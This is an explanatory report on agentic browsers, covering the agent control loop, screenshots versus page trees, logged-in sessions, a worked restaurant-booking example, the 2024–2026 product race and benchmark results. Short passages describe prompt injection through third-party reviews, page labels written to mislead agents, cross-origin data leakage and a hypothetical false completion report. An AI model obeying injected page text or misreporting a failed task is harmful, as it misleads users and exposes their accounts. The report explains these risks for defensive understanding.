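# Agentic browsers: the race to build AI assistants that operate the web, and whether they should work in view or in the background

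## What is an agentic browser, and how does it carry out a task?

An agentic browser is a web browser, browser extension or app in which an AI model can act on web pages as well as read them. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a table or returning a parcel, and the software clicks, types and moves from page to page until it reaches the goal or gives up. The browser agent does this work. It consists of a large language model and the code around it, which engineers call the harness. The model chooses each step, and the harness performs it in the browser and sends the result back to the model.

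A browser that only summarises pages also uses a language model, but it shows the output to the reader and changes nothing on the website. An agentic browser can act on the website, so a wrong click can cancel an order. Some products do both. Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* describes a side panel, useful for summarising articles or open tabs, and a separate "auto browse" function, which carries out multi-step tasks on websites.

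Scripted automation is much older than agentic browsers. A programmer writes a script for a known site and specifies in advance which buttons to press, so a change of layout can break it. Early research systems went a little further, with hand-written rules or training on one kind of task, but *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they lacked general language understanding and could not plan long tasks. Browser agents often drive the browser through the same tools that scripts use, but a model picks the next step at run time from whatever the page contains, so they can work on a site that nobody prepared for them.

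### The control loop

Every browser agent runs a loop. The harness captures a screenshot or reads the page's structure, then sends the result to the model with the user's request. The model chooses an action and returns it in a fixed format. In an example from Google's developer guide *Computer Use*, the action is a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a note that it is meant to select the search box. Google's models place every point on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 units, so the harness has to convert the coordinates to pixels. In a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the click lands at pixel (648, 108). The harness then executes the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the model chooses the next action.

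The model can return several actions in one turn of the loop. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the example of clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. The harness runs the actions in order. If one fails, it skips the rest, because the model planned them on the assumption that the earlier ones would work.

The loop stops when the model returns a plain answer instead of an action. According to Google's *Computer Use model and tool*, an error, a safety block or a refusal by the user can also end it. Developers usually add a limit on steps or time. The agent described in *WebFovea* (Han, 2026), which came second in a 2026 contest for finding facts on live websites, was limited to 80 steps and 30 minutes per task. Han used the same model in all four contest entries, but changes to the harness raised the score from 31 to 57 out of 100. Each entry combined several changes, and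 live sites vary between runs, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any single change. Still, the scores suggest that an agent can fail often for reasons that have little to do with the model's reasoning.

### What the agent observes

A screenshot is a picture of the part of the page that fits in the window. The model finds its target in the picture and outputs coordinates.

The alternative is to give the model the page's own structure as text. A browser holds each page in memory as a tree of elements, called the Document Object Model (DOM). It also builds an accessibility tree for screen readers, which gives each element's role and label. The harness converts one of these trees to text and gives every element an identifier, so the model receives lines such as `textbox, "Search docs", ref_3`. To type in that box, the model names ref_3 instead of giving coordinates.

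Screenshots can leave out information an agent needs. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives the simplest case, a button below the visible area, which the agent can find only by scrolling. Han found less obvious cases. The browser draws the options of an ordinary dropdown menu outside the page, so they never appeared in the screenshot, and in one task the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up. Some charts show their values only when the pointer hovers over them.

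An agent can also misclick when its coordinates are scaled incorrectly. The service that ran Han's model shrank each screenshot from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to about 1,440 by 810, but the harness read the model's coordinates as if they referred to the full-size screenshot. Every click therefore landed at three quarters of its intended distance from the top-left corner. After Han corrected the conversion, clicks on three test targets that had missed by 122 to 189 pixels landed within 5 pixels. Successes on 24 practice tasks rose from 8 to 20, though that version of the agent also included other changes.

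Page structure avoids this fault, since a reference still points to the right button after the layout shifts. But according to Anthropic, it can miss interfaces that a script draws on a canvas, embedded video, very long lists that the page loads in pieces, and elements inside frames from another site. Han also found sites whose DOM holds rarely used characters that only the site's own font turns into digits. On one site, these characters made up 3.5 per cent of a line, and they were the number that the task required. Labels can also mislead the agent. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Verifiable Action Card* that the page's author controls the labels and can describe a button to the agent in words that no human visitor would see.

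Anthropic's tool offers both methods. The company recommends references wherever the tree is usable and coordinates elsewhere, partly because reading the tree often costs less than processing a screenshot. Even together, the two methods don't reliably show the model which party's server supplied each frame on a page, although the browser has this information. Iqbal (2026) observes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button both reach the model as mere text.

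### Where the browser runs, and as whom

An agent can be built into a local browser, work through an extension in the user's existing browser, or operate a cloud browser.

A local browser runs on the user's own machine, but the model normally does not. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a US appeals court opinion, Judge Smith (2026) describes this arrangement in Perplexity's browser, Comet. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact the shop's servers directly. Classifications can confuse where the browser runs with where the model runs. Syros and colleagues list the browser Dia as a cloud-based agent, whereas Iqbal treats it as a browser with a built-in agent. It helps to ask where the browser runs and consider the model's location separately.

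An extension adds the agent to an existing browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions one such extension needs, including "scripting", which lets it read page text, and "debugger", which lets it click, type and take screenshots.

A cloud browser runs on the provider's servers. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and sign-ins. It does not use the open tabs, history or saved passwords of the browser on the user's device, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

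Where an agent runs matters largely because of logged-in sessions, in which a website treats whoever controls the browser as the account holder. When a user signs in, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. An agent in that browser can then open the user's orders, read their messages and write in their name without a password. An extension in someone's everyday browser may have access to dozens of these sessions, which is why Anthropic advises users to consider a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. A cloud browser starts with no logged-in sessions. Notebookcheck described the process ChatGPT's cloud browser has used to add them since August 2026, in which the agent stops at a login page, the user types the password into a form, and the resulting session stays on a computer at OpenAI.

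Wherever the browser runs, the harness sends page text, screenshots or both from the browser to the provider's model, which can choose a step only from what it receives. This can include more than the task needs. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working is captured in screenshots and becomes part of the conversation. An agent looking up one invoice in an inbox may also send the subject lines of nearby emails.

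### Booking a table for four

Google's product page *Help right where you need it* offers auto browse for "booking the perfect reservation". Suppose a user wants a table at Lina's, an invented restaurant. Some of the booking steps are consequential actions, which are actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as paying, sending, submitting or deleting.

1. The user types the request: a table for four at Lina's on Friday 18 December at 7.30 pm, under the user's own name.
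2. The harness opens the restaurant's website and reads the accessibility tree. The model receives a short list of links, among them "Menu" and "Reservations", each with a reference.
3. The model chooses "Reservations" and the harness clicks it. This commits the user to nothing.
4. The old references no longer work on the new page, so the harness observes again. The booking form belongs to a separate reservations company and sits in an embedded frame that the accessibility tree does not describe. The model asks for a screenshot.
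5. The model chooses a party of four. Because the dropdown's options do not show in the screenshot, the harness sets the value directly instead of clicking through the menu.
6. The model selects 18 December. The next screenshot shows free tables at 7.00 and 8.15 only, a case the request did not cover. The agent could ask. Suppose it picks 7.00.
7. The agent types the user's name, telephone number and email address. This is a consequential action, even though the agent has not submitted the form. OpenAI tells developers that typing sensitive information into a form counts as transmitting it, and with reason, since a script on the page can read a field before anyone presses a button.
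8. The form asks for a card number to cover a no-show fee. Entering it is a consequential action. Some agents leave this step to the user: Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from handling sensitive card data.
9. Only the "Confirm reservation" button remains. Clicking it is a consequential action, because it sends the booking and accepts the fee. The agent stops and shows the user the restaurant, the date, the time, the party size and the fee. The user accepts, and the harness clicks.

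The agent should then run the loop once more, because another guest may have just taken the 7.00 table, causing the page to return an error. If the agent announced a successful booking anyway, it would be making a false completion report, which means saying that a task is done when the website's records show that it is not. OpenAI's sample booking program for developers guards against this by checking the saved fields and the confirmation after it submits a fictional reservation.

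### Working in view or out of sight

In visible execution, the agent works step by step where the user can watch, interrupt or take over. A user watching the booking could notice at step 6 that the agent had settled for 7.00, and object before it entered any personal details. In background execution, the agent works unseen, often for minutes or hours, then reports back. The nine steps are the same, but the user first learns of the earlier time at step 9, when the card number is already in the form.

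An agent can work in view or in the background whether its browser runs on the user's computer or elsewhere. Claude in Chrome operates in the user's own browser and can keep going after the user switches to another tab, notifying them when it needs permission or has finished. ChatGPT's agent has used a browser hosted by OpenAI, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains how a user can take control partway through a task and then hand it back.

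Step 9 contains an approval point, where the agent must stop until the user accepts or refuses a proposed action. Steps 7 and 8 could contain one too, depending on the product. Permission to use a website is separate from these approvals. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, a user who permanently allows a site must still confirm consequential actions there, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. If the model returns "type the card number" and "click Confirm" in a single turn, a harness that asks only once per turn may run the second action when the user has approved only the first. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* therefore tells developers to make the approval check before each action.

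Some checks run without the user. An automated reviewer is a second model that checks an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it. Claude in Chrome screens each action this way, and by default its side panel interrupts the user only when something needs approval.

### Other people's text on the page

Lina's booking form came from another company, and the restaurant's page might also carry reviews by strangers. Prompt injection means putting text or images in content that an agent reads so that the agent treats them as instructions. A reviewer could do this by including a sentence addressed to agents rather than diners.

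Browsers already enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents a script running under one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is a site's identity as given by its scheme (http or https), host name and port number, and all three must match exactly. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page whose http and https versions count as different origins.

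The policy restricts scripts on a page, and a browser agent is not one of them. The agent keeps a history of what it has read, and Wang and colleagues show that data from one origin can stay in that history and end up in a form on another, with or without an attacker. Sometimes the user wants this to happen. If the agent had looked up the telephone number for step 7 in the user's email, it would have carried private data from one origin to another to do what the user asked.

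## Who builds these agents, and how has the race gone?

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the search company Perplexity have led the development of browser agents. Microsoft, Opera, Amazon and some start-ups also build them. During 2025, several of these companies tried to get people to switch to a new browser. By December 2026, OpenAI had shut down its browser, and most of the competition had moved to Chrome itself, Chrome extensions and desktop apps.

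### Prototypes and the launches of 2025

Anthropic was first, releasing computer use in October 2024. It let developers have Claude, Anthropic's AI model, operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Developers had to supply the machine and much of the software connecting Claude to it. On 11 December Google showed Project Mariner, a research prototype that worked as a Chrome extension. It could shop and fill in forms, and the user could step in at any time. OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025, at first only for US subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. It worked in a cloud browser, which the user watched through an ordinary web page.

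Unlike these products, Comet required people to give up their existing browser. Perplexity released it for Windows and macOS on 9 July 2025, initially to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The same month, OpenAI merged Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent, and Microsoft added Copilot Mode to its Edge browser. In August, Anthropic began testing an extension, Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers. At the end of September, Opera started shipping Neon, a subscription browser separate from its free one.

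The Browser Company, a New York start-up, had opened a test version of its browser, Dia, in June. Dia's assistant sat in the address bar and at first mostly answered questions about open pages rather than carrying out tasks on them. In September Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as the project tracker Jira, agreed to pay $610 million in cash for the company. Dia opened to all owners of recent Macs on 9 October.

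OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. It was available worldwide to free and paying users, but only on macOS, with versions for Windows and phones to follow (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). Plus, Pro and Business subscribers also got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT opened tabs and clicked through tasks in the user's browser. The agent could not download files, run code, install extensions or reach other apps on the computer. On banking sites and some others, it paused to make sure the user was watching.

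### Google puts an agent in Chrome

Google added auto browse to Chrome on 28 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control* (2026). The company presented it as the next step after autofill, which enters addresses and card numbers in forms. Tabriz reported in *The new era of browsing* that testers had used it to schedule appointments, collect tax documents, get quotes from plumbers and speed up driving licence renewals. If the user allows it, the agent can sign in with passwords stored in Google Password Manager. Chrome users on an eligible plan could use auto browse without installing a new browser or moving their bookmarks.

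However, few Chrome users had a plan that included auto browse. Google first offered it as a preview for US subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, its more expensive AI plans, and then widened access slowly. It closed Project Mariner on 4 May. *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) dates the Android release to May, but *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reported on 18 August that Google was only then bringing Gemini in Chrome to Android users across the US, with auto browse for Pro and Ultra subscribers. A staged release would explain both dates.

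Google also gave web access to a second product, its Spark assistant. On 3 August, *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities* (Bonk, 2026) reported that Spark could run errands on the web with the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords. By October, auto browse had reached Pro and Ultra subscribers in India on desktop and Android, according to *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala).

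Google most recently expanded access to auto browse on 3 December 2026, when it added the agent to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India. Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, had used it to complete a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter. McNeal notes that Google sells AI Plus in over 160 countries and territories, so most of the plan's market still lacks the agent. McNeal's description of auto browse as "cloud-based" fits the Gemini model, which runs on Google's servers, better than it fits the browser. Google's launch pictures show the agent working on a travel booking in an ordinary Chrome window, with a button for taking over the task.

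### OpenAI closes Atlas

From the start of March 2026, when Atlas was less than five months old, OpenAI worked openly on a desktop "super" app that would combine ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding agent, Codex, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. OpenAI's stated reason, as summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Confirms Desktop Superapp to Unite ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas*, was that merging its desktop apps would reduce fragmentation and improve quality. The applications chief, Fidji Simo, led the project.

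The result was ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026, an agent that can use a person's apps, files and browser and work unattended for hours. It can turn customer research into a marketing brief, or update a slide deck when an email arrives. OpenAI released the model that powers it, GPT-5.6, on the same day. Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, adding to competition for professional AI tools* (2026) treated the launch as part of a growing contest to sell AI tools for professional use.

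OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced a staggered release of ChatGPT Work. On the web and phones, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers got it first, with Plus and Business to follow within days. The desktop app offered it on every plan, including the free one. That app also absorbed Codex and had a built-in browser. OpenAI updated its Chrome extension to make ChatGPT available in Chrome's sidebar. The company disclosed the closure of Atlas in one sentence near the end of the announcement's passage on web and desktop tools.

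The product was still complicated after OpenAI merged the apps. At launch, tasks started on the web or a phone ran in the cloud and did not appear in the desktop app, while desktop tasks and local files stayed on the user's computer. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted OpenAI's explanation and described it as the company "trying (unsuccessfully) to clarify ChatGPT Work".

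OpenAI gave Atlas users about 30 days to leave before the shutdown, which it set for 9 August 2026, nine months and nineteen days after the launch. It directed them to the desktop app or the Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users to export their bookmarks as a file and save any pages they needed, because browsing history and open tabs would not transfer automatically. Users could not transfer active sign-ins to another browser at all.

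On 15 October, the extension gained its most important function, the ability to operate the user's Chrome tabs. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes its two modes. In Chat, ChatGPT can read open tabs to answer a question, such as which of three couches has the best return policy. In Work, it can also act in those tabs, including sending messages, completing forms and downloading files. In one of OpenAI's sample requests, the user asks ChatGPT to fill in an event registration form "and stop before submitting". OpenAI advertised the update for all ChatGPT plans, but Rijo could not establish whether tab control works on all of them.

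OpenAI gave the extension more freedom in Google's browser than it first gave the agent in Atlas, its own browser. The extension can download files, which the Atlas agent could not do a year earlier, and it works in the browser where many people are already signed in to their accounts.

### The other developers in late 2026

Anthropic never released a separate browser. *Claude Cowork can now run in a Chrome sidebar* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 12 August 2026 that Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, had come to its Chrome extension. Two weeks later the extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, left beta on all paid plans, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* explains that the extension opens new tabs for its work and shares the browser's login state.

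The company has also put a browser inside its desktop app. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* promotes it as a way for Claude to open and use sites while the user does something else, separate from the user's own tabs and logins. With this, Anthropic and OpenAI both had an extension for work in the user's own accounts and a second browser within a desktop app.

Microsoft seems to be moving in a similar direction. *Copilot on Windows 11 is getting its own built-in browser* (Endicott, 2026) reported in September that the company was testing a browser inside its Copilot app. Its modest purpose was to open links within Copilot, as many phone apps do, instead of in Edge or Chrome. Microsoft already owns a browser, so the test suggests that it now cares at least as much about keeping people in its assistant as in its browser.

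New companies are still entering the market. On 29 July, Pal (2026) reported in *Former Perplexity engineer launches new Polar AI browser* that Polar had raised $5.7 million for a browser that automates repetitive work tasks. OpenAI had announced the end of Atlas less than three weeks earlier.

The table covers the four companies that made most of the news in 2026. Many of the products can work either in view or in the background, so the fourth column lists each product's usual mode.

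| Product | Developer | Where the browser runs | Visible or background by default | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto browse in Chrome | Google | The user's own Chrome | Visible; the user can take over | For paying subscribers; AI Plus added in the US and India on 3 December |
| ChatGPT Work on web and mobile | OpenAI | Cloud | Background | Available since July |
| ChatGPT desktop app | OpenAI | Built-in browser on the user's computer | Mixed: the user can follow the work or leave it running | Available since July, on every plan |
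| ChatGPT extension | OpenAI | The user's own Chrome | Visible | Controls open tabs since 15 October |
| Claude in Chrome | Anthropic | The user's own Chrome | Visible, but continues if the user changes tabs | On all paid plans; out of beta since August |
| Claude Cowork's built-in browser | Anthropic | Desktop app on the user's computer | Background | Available |
| Comet | Perplexity | Separate browser on the user's device | Visible, with background assistants as an extra | Active; browser control has cost credits since September |
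| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | Separate browser on the user's Mac | Visible | Closed on 9 August |
| Project Mariner | Google | Chrome extension, later also the cloud | Visible at first | Closed on 4 May |

### What the developers compete for

Much of the contest is over distribution, meaning whose agent people already have in front of them when they have a task to hand over. Chrome leads by a wide margin. StatCounter, which measures web traffic, put its worldwide share at about 69 per cent in September 2025. In July 2026, Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) gave StatCounter's figure as 71 per cent, with more than 60 per cent in France. The new AI browsers did not visibly reduce Chrome's share during their first year.

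Those percentages may undercount browsers such as Comet and Dia, which are built on Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome also runs on, because a traffic counter may mistake them for Chrome. The percentages also don't measure how much people use agents, since most people with Chrome don't pay for auto browse. Reliable figures for agent use are scarce. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over a million of them for work outside software development, but it did not say how many used it to operate websites.

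A browser also brings search traffic, because its maker chooses the default search engine for questions typed in the address bar. This mattered most to Perplexity, whose main product was a search engine. When the company made Comet free on 2 October 2025, it reported that people had asked Perplexity 6 to 18 times as many questions on their first day with the browser, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost*. These early users were subscribers to the top plan and people who had joined a waiting list. The increase shows why Perplexity wanted a browser, but it covers only the day they first tried Comet and doesn't measure how much they searched a month later.

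OpenAI put more weight on context, the information about a person's work and habits that helps an assistant give useful answers. When it launched Atlas, OpenAI said that "your browser is where all of your work, tools, and context come together". Atlas's optional "browser memories" let users ask for a summary of all the job advertisements they had looked at the previous week. This information is also sensitive. Perplexity now faces a class action in California, summarised in Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (1 December 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Comet sends the full address of every page a user visits to the company's servers, even if the user has turned off access to browsing history and never opens the assistant. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

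The companies are also competing over shopping. In one of Tabriz's examples, auto browse uses a photograph of a party to find similar decorations for sale, puts them in a basket within a budget and applies discount codes. Such an agent can influence which shops get the order. Google has developed a common standard for these purchases, the Universal Commerce Protocol, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. Amazon offers developers a toolkit for building browser agents, Nova Act, but it also runs a shop and has sued Perplexity over Comet's activity there.

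Subscriptions and usage fees bring in money more directly. An agent runs the model at every step, so a long task costs the provider far more than a single question. OpenAI tells customers that complex tasks in ChatGPT Work may use more of their plan's allowance. Sacra's *Perplexity Targets Prosumer Work Against Claude*, an investor research report, says that Perplexity had abandoned search advertising by February 2026 and turned to paid software for work, reasoning that one customer who runs an agent all day can be worth far more than a casual searcher. That month it launched Perplexity Computer, which splits a job among several AI models and charges by use. Subscribers to its Max plan got 10,000 credits a month, according to The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity introduces Perplexity Computer*.

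The companies have unequal assets. Google owns both the leading browser and a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong models, but their extensions depend on a browser that a competitor controls. Perplexity has a browser, but it was buying an essential part of Computer from its rivals when the product launched. Computer then used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for its core reasoning and models from Google and OpenAI for some other jobs.

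### Why the separate browser lost ground

Clubic says Atlas ended because people were too attached to their existing browsers to switch, so the separate browser failed even though its features survived in other products. The terms of the shutdown support the point about attachment. Someone who changes browser has to transfer bookmarks and passwords and sign in to each site again, and OpenAI built import tools into Atlas to make the move easier. An extension avoids most of this work because the user is already signed in.

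The extension also weakened OpenAI's original case for owning a browser. The company had wanted access to the context in a browser, and by October 2026 its extension could read a user's open tabs in Chrome. The extension could not set the default search engine or redesign the whole window, but an agent can fill in forms without doing either.

Atlas had other problems besides people's attachment to Chrome. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes in the publication's own earlier test of Atlas. The agent also couldn't access the computer's files or other apps, and many office tasks begin with a spreadsheet and end with an email. A desktop app with a built-in browser suits those tasks better. Atlas also launched only on Macs, which excluded most computer users.

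Browsers also need continual security maintenance, as OpenAI reminded departing users. A company that makes an extension instead leaves much of that work to Google.

It isn't possible to say how much each of these mattered. OpenAI gave no user numbers when it closed Atlas, so Clubic's statement that the browser never found an audience is a plausible inference from the closure. OpenAI's own explanation, that it had too many desktop apps, would have applied even to a browser with a fair number of users.

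### Comet, the browser that stayed

Comet is the obvious test of any claim that separate AI browsers could not last. It reached Android in November 2025 and the iPhone in March 2026, where it climbed to third place in Apple's US App Store, according to Clubic. That ranking reflects interest at launch and doesn't show how many people kept using the browser. Clubic also argues, without giving usage figures, that Comet's momentum with the general public never recovered from two setbacks around that time. Security researchers publicised ways to steal data through the agent, and on 11 March, a week before the iPhone release, a US court ordered Perplexity to stop automated purchases on Amazon.

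Perplexity nevertheless kept developing Comet. In October 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo* (Cubbins, 2026) described a new version with better tab behaviour and support for Apple's folding phone. A separate browser can therefore last at least nine months after an agent arrives in Chrome, so a general rule that such browsers cannot survive is too strong.

Perplexity had a reason to persist that OpenAI lacked. Each Comet user might become a regular user of its search engine, whereas ChatGPT already had a huge audience and could reach people without a browser. But Perplexity no longer includes the agent free with Comet. In September it began requiring Computer credits for the function that controls web pages, as Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, and Pro subscribers complained that they were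 already paying. Comet remains a separate browser, but the agent that set it apart in 2025 is now metered. That fits the view that the agent's work is the source of revenue and the browser is one of several ways to deliver it.

Dia and Polar suggest that a separate browser may have better prospects in the workplace. Clubic describes Dia as having retreated into business use under Atlassian, and Polar has aimed at workplace tasks from the start. An employer can choose a browser for its staff, install it on their computers and connect it to the company's software, which avoids much of the difficulty of persuading people one at a time. Neither product has yet shown that this works. Dia was still available only on Macs in March 2026, and Polar's $5.7 million is less than a hundredth of what Atlassian paid for The Browser Company.

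## How reliable are browser agents on real websites?

Browser agents are fairly dependable on short look-up tasks but much less so on long tasks or those that end with submitting a form. In tests published in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 98 per cent of the easy tasks in one benchmark and 11 per cent of the hard ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a third of a set of everyday errands. Newer models have since replaced both. Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Fara-7B, a small model, scored 73.5 per cent on a well-known set of web tasks and 40.4 per cent on a stricter version of the same set.

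### How researchers test an agent

Some benchmarks use copies of websites that the researchers host themselves, so they can reset a site after each attempt, let the agent place orders, and check the outcome with a script. WebArena, from 2024, has 812 tasks on five such sites. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that its largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, scored higher than two much bigger Chinese models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of the test.

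Copies of websites leave out much of what makes real sites difficult, such as puzzles that screen out bots, changing layouts and failed page loads. WAREX (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2026) adds some of these difficulties by running existing benchmarks with unstable networks and pages.

Other benchmarks use live websites. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 sites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 sites. Researchers can't let an agent buy hundreds of real products, so most of these tasks only involve finding something. They also can't check the site's database, so a grader, usually another AI model, has to judge the result from the agent's trace, the record of its actions and screenshots.

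A log of the browser's requests is better evidence than a screenshot because it shows whether a form was submitted. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses such logs to check each part of a task separately, and tests the checks on a recording of the task done correctly before applying them to agents.

### Errands that end in a submitted form

Testing purchases and bookings on live sites requires a way to stop the agent from actually buying anything. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blocks only the request that would complete the task, which the browser sends when the user presses the last button. A person first completed each task and marked that request. When an agent triggered it, the test software recorded its contents and stopped it from reaching the site. Everything before that happened on the real website. The benchmark has 153 tasks on 144 sites, including purchases, appointments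 and job applications.

Eight models tried the tasks with the same harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 33.3 per cent, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 26.1 and GLM-5 at 24.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks.

GPT-5.4 often gave up early, averaging 13 tool calls per task against 42 for Qwen 3.5. Six of the eight models also reached the final confirmation page on many tasks but did not submit, which ClawBench counts as a failure. In a product that asks the user to approve the final step, stopping there could be correct, since the user could then complete the errand. The scores therefore measure whether an agent finishes alone, and probably understate what it could do for a user who is available to confirm.

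Other features of the design also make the agents look more reliable than they are. The researchers left out tasks that require a code sent to a phone or an identity check. Because the final request never reaches the site, the test can't detect an order that the site would have rejected.

The grader was itself Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compared each agent's trace with the person's. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on 93 per cent of Sonnet's runs and 85 per cent of GPT-5.4's, but nearly all the agreement on GPT-5.4 came from obvious failures. The grader passed 10 of GPT-5.4's 153 runs and the reviewers passed 13, yet they disagreed on 23, so no run was passed by both. GPT-5.4 clearly did badly, but these verdicts don't show which errands it can do. For Sonnet, the same arithmetic gives 47 shared passes out of 51 and 53, so its score is much more reliable.

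### Long tasks

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks across several live websites. Ninety of the tasks come from people's real browsing histories, and the researchers wrote the rest or had GPT-5.4 draft them. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game date, travel and lodging for each. A task has about six requirements, which an AI grader checks one at a time, and the agent succeeds only if it meets them all.

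In these April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 met 69 per cent of the requirements on average but completed only 44.5 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 33.5 per cent. Opus's success rate was 97.8 per cent on easy tasks, 71.7 on medium and 11.0 on hard. Hard tasks make up more than half the set, so the overall figure reflects the mix of tasks as much as the model.

The two models tended to fail differently. Opus often kept gathering information until it reached the 100-step limit, without writing the document the user had asked for. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a detailed, sensible plan, then stopped after a few steps. A full 100 steps took Opus about half an hour, which is a long time for a user to watch, and cost about $2.50.

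Scores fall further when agents must produce a finished piece of work. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave agents 110 tasks that require web research and then a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office software. The best agent fully succeeded on fewer than 3 per cent of the tasks. It scored about 35 to 70 per cent on measures that give partial credit, but the results were often unusable, for example because the agent had failed on the visual parts of a presentation.

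Tasks in WebRetriever, another live benchmark, require a single exact answer from a named site, and people verify the result. On its leaderboard, as Han reproduced it in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16 per cent, both using Anthropic's own agent software. Opus is the larger type of model, so not all of that difference comes from newer training, but it still suggests that scores more than a few months old can be well out of date.

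### Five products compared with people

Most benchmarks test a model inside the researchers' own harness. In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead tested products as customers receive them, in November and December 2025. The 198 tasks spanned several sites and involved using awkward controls, such as sliders and maps, or reading charts. Manus completed 8 per cent of the tasks, Fellou 7, Comet 6, Genspark 5 and Dia 4.

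Twelve computer science graduate students, given an hour for each task, completed only 10 per cent of the tasks. A run counted as a success only if it met every requirement, including those on the format of the answer. Xu and colleagues found that in the failed attempts, the students had typically missed one requirement somewhere in a long task. On partial credit, Comet scored higher than the students, with 48 per cent against 35.

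Capable people fail this test nine times out of ten, so it mostly measures completeness against a strict checklist. The results therefore don't show that agents are nearly as good as people at using the web. The ranking of the products is also weak evidence, because only about eight tasks separate first place from last, and several of the researchers worked at the company that makes Fellou.

CAP is more informative about where agents fail. They almost never managed to read a value off a chart, and they had great trouble selecting a date range, an ordinary step in booking a hotel.

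| Benchmark | Tasks | Grader | Best agent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawBench | 153 errands on 144 live sites, final request blocked | AI model, with a person's run for comparison | 33.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) |
| Odysseys | 200 long tasks on live sites | AI model, one requirement at a time | 44.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 (April 2026) |
| WebRetriever | 1,550 questions on 800 live sites | Human-verified | 47%, Claude Opus 4.8 (as of October 2026) |
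| The Hard Part Comes After Search | 110 tasks ending in a document, spreadsheet or slides | Scripts and AI models | Under 3% (September 2026) |
| CAP | 198 tasks across several live sites | AI model, using a checklist | 8%, Manus (late 2025) |

### What is known about the current models

The table has no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest recent figures are for desktop work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also found Astra, with an updated harness, to be 1.9 times faster on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, but that result measures speed rather than reliability. Its November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promises further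 improvement in computer use.

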